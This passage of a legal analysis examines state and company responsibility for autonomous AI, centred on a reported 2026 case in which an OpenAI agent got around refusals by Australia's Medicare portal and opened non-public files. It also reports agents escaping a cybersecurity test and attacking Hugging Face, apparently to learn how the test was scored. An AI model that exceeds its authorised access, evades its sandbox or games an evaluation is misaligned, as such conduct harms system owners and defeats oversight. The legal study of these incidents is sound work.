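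This plea has very little scope if the agent belongs to a private company. A duty of prevention requires only reasonable measures, so a home state that has taken them needs no excuse. A state that hasn't taken them can't plead impossibility, because unforeseen behaviour by the company's model doesn't stop officials from requiring tests.

### When a strike is an accident

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons uses the term "unintended engagement" for force that hits people or objects the operators did not mean to target. An unintended engagement does not necessarily violate the law. In March 2003, for example, an American Patriot missile battery in the Gulf mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew. The rules of international humanitarian law that protect civilians don't cover an ally's aircrew on a combat mission.

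The United States has argued in the expert group that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or an equipment malfunction does not in itself violate IHL. This is correct, because IHL requires feasible precautions rather than perfect results. A guided bomb with a broken fin may land on a house even though everybody took proper care. But calling the event a malfunction does not settle whether the law was broken, which depends on what people did beforehand.

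In June 1998, during the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia, Eritrean aircraft attacked the airport at Mekele in northern Ethiopia. Two of the bomb loads fell on a residential area around a school, killing more than fifty civilians. Eritrea called this an accident. The claims commission that the two countries had set up did not find that Eritrea had deliberately targeted the neighbourhood. It never established exactly what had gone wrong, though one possibility was that somebody had loaded the wrong target data into the aircraft's computers. In 2004 the commission still held Eritrea liable, because the aircrews and their superiors had not taken all feasible precautions.

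An unintended strike by an autonomous weapon is therefore an accident if the people who tested, approved and launched the weapon did what IHL required of them, and a violation if they didn't. A strike is harder to call an accident when the same fault has already caused an earlier one. On Boutin's account, a state can be in breach even before any strike if it keeps developing a system after learning that it can't comply with the law.

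The International Committee of the Red Cross goes further and wants states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, partly because their effects are indiscriminate. On this view, a government that says nobody could have known what its weapon would attack has admitted to a violation. The argument is strong for a weapon whose users can't say roughly where, when and at what it will fire. It is weaker for one that behaved as expected in ten thousand tests and failed on the next attempt, because soldiers accept similar odds of failure with ordinary shells.

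Outside the law on conducting hostilities, states have sometimes paid for unintended strikes. During the First World War, German airmen bombed La Chaux-de-Fonds in neutral Switzerland in 1915, and a French airman bombed Porrentruy, also in Switzerland, in 1917. Both bombings were put down to the airmen's negligence, and the government concerned promised to punish them and repair the damage. A government whose autonomous aircraft bombed a Swiss town by mistake would have no airman to punish, but it is hard to see why it should owe Switzerland any less.

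Some victims in these cases still receive nothing, because accidents happen even when an army is careful. Boutin asks whether the risk of malfunction justifies strict liability for military AI, and leaves the question for states to discuss.

### From intention to causation

Nuno Marques, who researches law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, argued in March 2026 that AI makes intention less useful as a test of responsibility. Governments accused of wrongdoing often say the harm resulted from a mistake. When an AI system carries out a cyber operation, this claim may be impossible to check, because the model, its training data and the network may have interacted to produce the harmful step in a way nobody can reconstruct. Marques therefore wants lawyers to ask what effects the operation had, whether the state's conduct caused them, and whether they were reasonably foreseeable when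 the state deployed the system.

Marques splits causation into two parts. Factual causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the state's conduct. The embassy case meets this test, because nobody would have opened the files without the ministry's agent. Legal causation requires a link that is direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. Marques's example is the Stuxnet malware, which spread well beyond the industrial systems it reportedly targeted. He argues that a state that releases such software must expect it to spread. He takes the same view of data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Because security researchers know the technique well, he thinks only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented attack might break the causal chain.

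This is persuasive on evidence, because a court can examine test reports and permission settings but can't find an intention that nobody had. It also helps explain how a state can be responsible for what an autonomous system does. The ILC's commentary requires an event to be "sufficiently connected to conduct" attributable to the state, and the decision to start an agent with a password and a network connection is closely connected to the break-in that follows, even if the agent took four hundred steps in between.

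Marques overstates how far courts have moved away from considering intention. He relies on *Nicaragua*, in which the ICJ used scale and effects to judge whether an armed attack had occurred. But in *Oil Platforms* (2003), the same court considered whether Iran had laid a mine with the specific intention of harming American ships, and found no proof that it had. Intention therefore still matters in the law on the use of force, the area he discusses.

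His foreseeability test could also work against the injured state. It depends on what sensible officials should have expected, so it is close to a test of carelessness. That helps a claimant under a rule that would otherwise require intent. But the rule on embassy archives requires no fault, so a court that added foreseeability to it would give the ministry a defence it doesn't have now. Foreseeability should therefore replace intent only where the primary rule allows it, and lawyers shouldn't add it to every rule just because an AI system is involved.

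### "The machine decided"

A supporter of the non-transfer principle could argue that its legal effect is clearest here. Once a claimant has identified an act attributable to the state and a primary rule that governs it, the principle prevents the state from blaming the machine.

If responsibility cannot pass to a machine, the ministry's decision to launch the agent remains the relevant human conduct, whatever the agent chose to do afterwards. This defeats two arguments that have some plausibility. Since a state can act only through human beings, a government could argue that the agent opened the files and no human did, so the state did not act. Or it could compare the agent to a saboteur, an outsider whose free choice comes between the ministry's harmless instruction and the harm. Both arguments would become more tempting as agents do more of the work. States that have affirmed the principle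 of human responsibility since 2018 could hardly use either argument about a weapon, and it would be embarrassing for them to use either about a trade ministry's software.

But both arguments would probably have failed even without the principle. A government is still answerable when its dam bursts unexpectedly, and someone who lights a fire on a windy day is responsible if it spreads. Article 23 already doesn't excuse most unexpected behaviour by software that the state chose and could switch off. The principle therefore mostly restates the law, but it is still somewhat useful because the claimant doesn't have to argue about whether an AI agent is more like a dam or a saboteur.

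The non-transfer principle might add a little to Article 23 at two points. Because the 2001 text no longer requires an external event, a government can try to describe its own agent's behaviour as beyond its control, and a court could cite the principle as a reason to reject that description. The principle might add more to the rule on assumed risk. According to the commentary, states can agree to give up the right to plead force majeure, usually by accepting a particular risk in advance. If states put the principle into a binding treaty and said there that they accept the risk of unforeseen behaviour by systems they deploy, no party could plead that behaviour as force majeure against another. The 2018 wording doesn't go nearly that far, because it refers to responsibility in general rather than to any particular risk.

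The principle can also be read too broadly. Suppose lightning damages a data centre and corrupts the instructions of a carefully tested government AI agent, which then opens a foreign file before anyone can stop it. The government should be able to invoke Article 23, because it is blaming the lightning rather than trying to transfer responsibility to the agent. If the principle barred this plea too, states would be liable for everything their machines do, which they have never accepted for AI.

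The principle does not help when the primary rule requires intent, because it keeps responsibility with people but doesn't create an intention that no person had. The army with the skewed targeting software has not committed genocide, even if its government affirms that humans remain responsible. Mukherjee and Chang proposed treating a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, but their proposal was meant for domestic courts. It would fit badly with genocide, for which the ICJ will infer intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. The outcome may change if officials see whom the software is selecting and leave it running for another month, because a court can then ask what they intended by that human decision.

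Rules that require knowledge fall somewhere in between. A state's monitoring software might record an agent entering a foreign hospital's network without any official reading the alert. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ inferred what Albania knew partly from what its lookouts must have seen. A court could reason similarly about officials who relied on software to keep watch. The non-transfer principle partly supports this inference, because a government that pleads ignorance because only its software recorded the intrusion is trying to leave responsibility with a machine.

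## The Australian Medicare portal incident under each view

On 18 June 2026, researchers at OpenAI asked an unreleased model, working as an agent with internet access, to find out what Australian governments spend on medicines. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*, the question was about spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, has a statistics portal that academics use. When the portal refused some of the agent's requests, the agent found a way around the refusals. Anthony Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that the agent had opened public and non-public files and written files to an internal server.

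OpenAI took almost two months to notice the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which dates the breach to 19 June, Canberra time, reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of old test and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff found the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government.

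The harm was slight. OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. He also said the information was not particularly sensitive and had since become public, according to National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access*. The government closed the portal, an old system, and moved its data elsewhere. OpenAI later disclosed activity on other Australian systems, including a health reporting system in Victoria and a fire history service in New South Wales.

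On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," Kwon said, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

### Did Australia complain to Washington?

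Albanese had a good opportunity to raise the breach with President Trump. His office learned of it on the weekend of 19 September, and he spoke to Trump at a gala dinner in New York the following Tuesday night. The New Daily's *Albanese meets Trump after President rejects AI call* (2026) describes the conversation as warm and mentions a selfie. When reporters later asked Albanese whether he had raised the breach, he declined to answer, according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI agent 'infiltrated' Australian government website, PM says*.

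His public complaints were all about OpenAI. He told Altman of Australia's "extreme concern", said there would "obviously be legal consequences", and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence that the federal police should investigate. A government taskforce is also examining who can be held accountable when an agent acts outside its developer's aims, according to *Albanese Ungkap Agen AI OpenAI Akses Portal Medicare Australia Tanpa Izin* (2026), an Indonesian report that draws on The Guardian. Neither government is known to have described the breach as a matter of state responsibility.

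Australia had reasons to confine the dispute to the company. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that Australia wants American AI firms to invest in the country, and that Washington had already criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16. Trump had also just used his UN speech to reject calls for more protection against AI.

Australia wouldn't lose its claim, if it has one, by staying silent for a few months. Under the ILC Articles, a state loses a claim by waiving it or through conduct that amounts to letting it lapse. In 1992 the ICJ allowed Nauru to sue Australia over phosphate mining that predated Nauru's independence in 1968.

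### The six views on the actual facts

On the broadest view, the non-transfer principle applies to OpenAI's agent and means that the agent is not the responsible party, which nobody had claimed it was. OpenAI's first statement did say that "our models took actions we did not intend", which slightly suggests that the models were at fault, but Kwon's apology was on behalf of the company. On the narrower view, the principle does not apply, since a search for prescription statistics is neither a weapon nor part of a war. Australia is in the same position either way, because even the broadest view doesn't determine whether OpenAI, the United States or both should be held responsible.

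None of the grounds for attributing conduct to a state applies to the United States on these facts. OpenAI's own research team started the agent, and nothing public suggests that US officials asked for the research, paid for it or knew about it. OpenAI has US military contracts, but that separate work doesn't make this run the government's conduct. Trump did not adopt the breach as American conduct by opposing limits on AI in general in a speech he gave before the breach was public.

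**Prevention.** Australia would first have to overcome the US position that states have no general duty of due diligence in cyberspace. It would then have to show that the harm was significant, which would be difficult because its own deputy prime minister has called the impact minor.

The third problem is what the US government could have expected on 18 June. Some agents had already broken into real systems. The Insider's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during tests in May. But Google admitted this only in September, and Anadolu Agency dates Anthropic's first disclosure of similar breaches to 30 July. Albanese argued that the Medicare breach was foreseeable anyway, because AI companies had warned that AI might start acting on its own (tv3.lt's *„OpenAI“ agentas be leidimo įsibrovė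 į vyriausybės sistemas*). A warning that general might satisfy the environmental standard of foreseeable risk, but not *Corfu Channel*, which requires knowledge of the particular danger.

Australia could point to one clear omission by the United States, which had no legislation requiring OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026). When two members of Congress asked the company about similar cases, it refused to answer. But a disclosure law could only have shortened the wait for a report, not prevented the breach, since OpenAI didn't know about it until August. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest models 15 days to report a serious incident. If the United States had copied that deadline and counted this breach as serious, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it did. To win on prevention, Australia would need to show that a measure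 such as mandatory testing or live monitoring would have stopped the agent, and the claim would probably fail.

**Absolute liability.** If states had an AI treaty modelled on the Liability Convention, the United States would be the obvious state to pay, because the company that trained and ran the model is based there. Australia would not have to prove carelessness, but it would struggle to show damage, because nobody died and the copied statistics were barely secret.

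Only the cost of the investigation and clean-up remains. Suppose this came to A$2 million, of which A$1.5 million was salaries that the government would have paid anyway. If Australia followed Canada's approach to the fallen satellite, it would claim the other A$500,000. The United States might reply that Australia ran an outdated portal and failed to detect the intrusion. Under the Convention, such failures would reduce the payment only if they amounted to gross negligence, which seems unlikely for a website that held no personal data.

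**The company.** Australia has already obtained quite a lot from OpenAI without suing. Kwon promised that the company would notify breach victims immediately, monitor new models more closely in training, and search its tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. He also supported laws to make breach reporting mandatory. These promises aren't enforceable, but Australia plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027 that could make some of them law.

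A prosecution would be difficult. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, but the offender must intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. Prosecutors can prove a company's intent by showing that its corporate culture tolerated the offence. They would still have to show that the company's employee, officer or agent committed the act, and "agent" there means a person.

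Australia could also sue in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute, lets victims sue for losses of at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of responding to a break-in. A foreign government can qualify as a victim. But the statute requires intentional access and expressly rules out claims for negligent design of software. That exclusion could defeat Australia's claim, because building a model that does something its developer didn't intend is close to negligent design. An ordinary negligence claim would avoid the exclusion, but courts are usually reluctant to compensate purely financial loss.

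The table shows the result under each view, first on the actual facts and then with one fact changed.

| View | Actual facts | Agent working for a US agency | Breach after the July disclosures | People physically harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principle covers all AI | The agent is not responsible | The United States cannot blame the agent | No change | No change |
| Principle covers only weapons and war | Does not apply | Does not apply | No change | No change |
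| Attribution | Does not reach the United States | Reaches it if officials ran or controlled the agent, but the breach of a rule is disputed | No change | No change |
| Failure to prevent | Claim probably fails | Mostly unnecessary if the conduct is attributable | Much stronger, if the duty exists | Harm is clearly significant, but foresight remains a problem |
| Absolute liability, if states had agreed to it | United States pays some clean-up costs | No change | No change | United States pays for deaths and injuries |
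| Company liability | Apology and promises; damages uncertain | OpenAI may argue that it was acting for the government | Carelessness is easier to prove | Strong claims by the victims |

### If the agent had been working for a US agency

Suppose the US health department wanted to compare medicine prices and its own staff ran the agent. Their conduct would be attributable to the United States even if they had told the agent to use only published figures. If the department had instead bought a report from OpenAI, which ran the agent itself, OpenAI's conduct would probably not be attributable to the United States unless US officials had controlled the operation.

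Besides attribution, Australia would need to show a breach of a primary rule. The best candidate is sovereignty, but the United States and some other governments dispute that it covers an intrusion that causes no damage. The file the agent left on the server might help Australia's case a little because it altered the system slightly, though Information Age quotes OpenAI's email as calling it "a small test file". Australia would have a respectable claim, but it could easily lose.

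The non-transfer principle would be most useful to Australia in this version. The health department could not reply that its officials asked a harmless question and the agent chose to break in. But it would generally be immune from a lawsuit in an Australian court. Australian law makes an exception for death, injury and damage to tangible property caused by something done in Australia, but copied statistics are not tangible property.

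### If the breach had come after Hugging Face

In mid-July, less than a month after the Medicare breach, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a US group that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI didn't detect the break-in until about a week later, according to The Business Times' *Australia PM Albanese says OpenAI agent breached government website in June*.

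Further disclosures followed. Știrile ProTV's *Agent AI, implicat într-un incident de securitate în Australia* mentions that Anthropic found its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Meta and Google also reported incidents, and OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. By late September Albanese was citing reports that agents had infiltrated websites of the US commerce department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator (FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026)).

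If the Medicare breach had happened in October, the US government could not have claimed that it didn't know agents did such things, because they had already done them to the government itself. Australia could argue that any careful state would by then have required developers to restrict, or at least monitor, their agents' internet access during tests.

In its defense, the United States could point to the White House accord and to the new laws in California and Illinois, since the acts of an American state's legislature count as acts of the United States. But the accord is voluntary, and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. The United States could also argue that knowing about agents in general is different from knowing about this one, just as Albania could have known that people sometimes lay mines without knowing about the ones in its waters. That argument is good under *Corfu Channel*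 but weak under the environmental standard, so the result would depend on which duty, if either, a court applied to AI.

Part of the incident happened after the July warning. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August but waited four weeks to tell Australia, at a time when everybody in the industry knew about Hugging Face. The US government's failure to require prompt warnings is therefore easier to criticise than its failure to prevent the breach, but Australia would struggle to show how the delay harmed it.

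### If people had been physically harmed

Suppose the agent had instead disabled a system that pharmacists use to check prescriptions, and two patients had died after taking the wrong medicine. Under a space-style treaty, the United States would have to pay for both deaths even if no one had been careless. The victims' families could sue OpenAI for negligence without facing the usual obstacle to claims for financial loss.

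Attribution would not change, since the seriousness of an act does not make it a state's act. The analysis of prevention would change only in part. The deaths would easily count as significant harm, and damage to medical systems looks more like the physical harm in the older cases than copied files do. But in June 2026 the US government would have had no more reason to foresee the deaths than to foresee the actual breach. Deaths would increase the political pressure on Washington, and such pressure probably influences most settlements between governments more than the exact legal position does.

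### What Australia could demand

If Australia overcame all these problems and established that the United States had breached a duty to supervise its developers, it could first demand cessation, an end to the wrongful conduct. The intrusion is over, but the failure to supervise would be continuing, so the United States would have to start supervising. It could probably choose how, through licences, inspections or some other effective system.

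Australia could also ask for guarantees of non-repetition, as Germany asked of the United States in *LaGrand* (2001). Germany complained that American authorities had sentenced two German brothers to death without first telling them of their right to consular help. The ICJ accepted an American programme of training and information for officials as a sufficient general assurance. Australia could ask for a similar assurance, such as a rule that developers must test whether an agent respects access limits before connecting it to the internet. This would be more useful than Kwon's promises because it would also cover Anthropic, Google and every other developer in the United States.

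Reparation comes in three forms, and Australia could combine them:

- **Restitution** puts things back as they were. The United States might have to make OpenAI delete its copies of the files, though not before investigators and the courts had finished with them.
- **Compensation** covers financial loss, here mostly the cost of the investigation. Under Article 39 of the ILC Articles, a tribunal would take account of any negligence by Australia that contributed to the injury, and the outdated portal might count against it.
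- **Satisfaction** is for injuries that money doesn't measure, such as an affront to sovereignty. It usually consists of an acknowledgement or an apology.

A state can also have to pay a large sum for an affront. In 1986 the UN secretary-general ruled that France should apologise and pay New Zealand US$7 million for sinking the *Rainbow Warrior*, even though the ship did not belong to New Zealand. But France had acted deliberately and a man had died, so a tribunal would be unlikely to award Australia nearly as much for the opening of some statistics.

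If the United States refused to comply, Australia could take **countermeasures**. These are acts that would normally break an obligation to another state but are lawful when used to make that state stop its own breach and make reparation. For instance, Australia might suspend part of a data-sharing agreement. It would first have to ask the United States to comply, give notice of the measure and offer to negotiate, except for urgent steps to preserve its rights. The countermeasure would have to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. It could not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

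Countermeasures are risky when the underlying law is disputed. If Australia took them and a tribunal later found that the United States had no duty to supervise AI developers, Australia would have broken international law. It has safer options that require no finding against the United States. It could refuse to buy OpenAI's products for government offices, subject to its trade commitments, or require developers to pass tests before selling agents in Australia. The United States might find such steps unfriendly, but they would be lawful as long as they broke no obligation.

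### Who else could bring a claim?

Article 42 of the ILC Articles lets an injured state invoke another state's responsibility. If the United States owed Australia a duty not to let its territory be a source of harm to Australian systems, Australia would be the injured state. It could also claim for the systems in Victoria and New South Wales, since international law treats Australia as a single state. Germany would have to bring its own claim about the wiki and show an injury to Germany, not only to the wiki's owners.

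Article 48 allows uninjured states to bring a claim when the obligation breached protects a collective interest of a group they belong to, or is owed to the international community as a whole. Belgium relied on this idea against Senegal at the ICJ in 2012. Both were parties to the UN convention against torture, so Belgium could insist that Senegal prosecute or extradite a former president of Chad without showing that any of his victims was Belgian.

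A treaty on AI red lines could work the same way. If it prohibited self-replication in the interest of all its parties, New Zealand could complain about an American model that copied itself onto Australian servers, and could demand cessation, guarantees of non-repetition, and reparation for Australia's benefit. The International Law Commission left open whether a state in New Zealand's position could also take countermeasures.

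No such treaty exists. In September, more than 20 countries, including Australia, backed a call for control of the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). Such a call gives none of them a claim. Australia would almost certainly be alone over the Medicare breach.

### Why a court would need American consent

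The ICJ can decide a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. They can do this in advance for disputes in general, in a treaty on a particular subject, or by agreement after a dispute has begun. The United States had accepted its jurisdiction in general but withdrew that acceptance in 1985, while Nicaragua's case was in progress. Germany could bring *LaGrand* only because both countries had agreed to the court's jurisdiction over consular disputes. The United States withdrew from that agreement in 2005. No treaty gives the court jurisdiction over an American company's AI agent in an Australian server.

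The two governments could still agree to arbitrate, as Canada and the United States did over the smelter at Trail. But Washington would have little reason to let arbitrators decide whether it has a duty it denies. Even an ICJ judgment might not help, because only the UN Security Council can enforce one, and the United States has a veto there. It used that veto in 1986, when Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance.

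An advisory opinion would not need American consent. The General Assembly could ask the ICJ what duties states have regarding AI systems that companies run from their territory, much as it asked about states' duties on climate change. The question should be general, because the court may decline a request that is really an attempt to bring a dispute between two states before it without consent. The opinion would not award Australia any money, but it could settle whether the duty to prevent harm extends to AI, which would be worth more to Australia than recovering the cost of one investigation.

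### Who holds the evidence?

OpenAI holds most of the evidence of what the agent did. It has the agent's logs, instructions and permissions, and the results of any safety tests before the run. In its September email, the company offered to brief Services Australia and provide supporting evidence. Australian officials clearly understood the agent's actions only after a technical briefing on 22 September.

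The volume of records makes independent checking hard. According to The News' *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, OpenAI is reviewing 50 petabytes of records at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day and has notified over 100 organisations. It uses AI to sift the records, so a claimant may need to question how well that AI works as well as what it found. A tribunal should be reluctant to treat "our review found no evidence" as proof that nothing happened until someone outside the company has examined the records.

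Australia has its own server records, which its cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, is helping to examine. The records can confirm some of OpenAI's account, but not why the agent acted as it did. Australia also holds the evidence of its costs and some less helpful documents, including ones showing that an email about the breach went unread for a day and a half.

A claim against the United States, as distinct from OpenAI, would depend on what American officials knew before 18 June. It would matter whether developers had told any agency about earlier break-ins, whether officials had asked, and whether the government had rejected a proposed testing rule. Only the US government and the developers have full answers, and the government could classify its records.

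Australia has a few ways to get the rest. Its police can ask the US Justice Department for help with a criminal investigation. A US statute also allows a judge to order a company to produce documents for a case before a foreign or international tribunal. If the case has not begun, Australia would have to show that it was reasonably contemplating one. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may also make relevant records public without any action by Australia.

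Australia could not lawfully take the evidence it needs without permission. After British destroyers hit mines in the Corfu Channel, Britain sent minesweepers into Albanian waters without permission to secure the evidence. The ICJ relied partly on that evidence to hold Albania responsible, but it also found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by collecting it.
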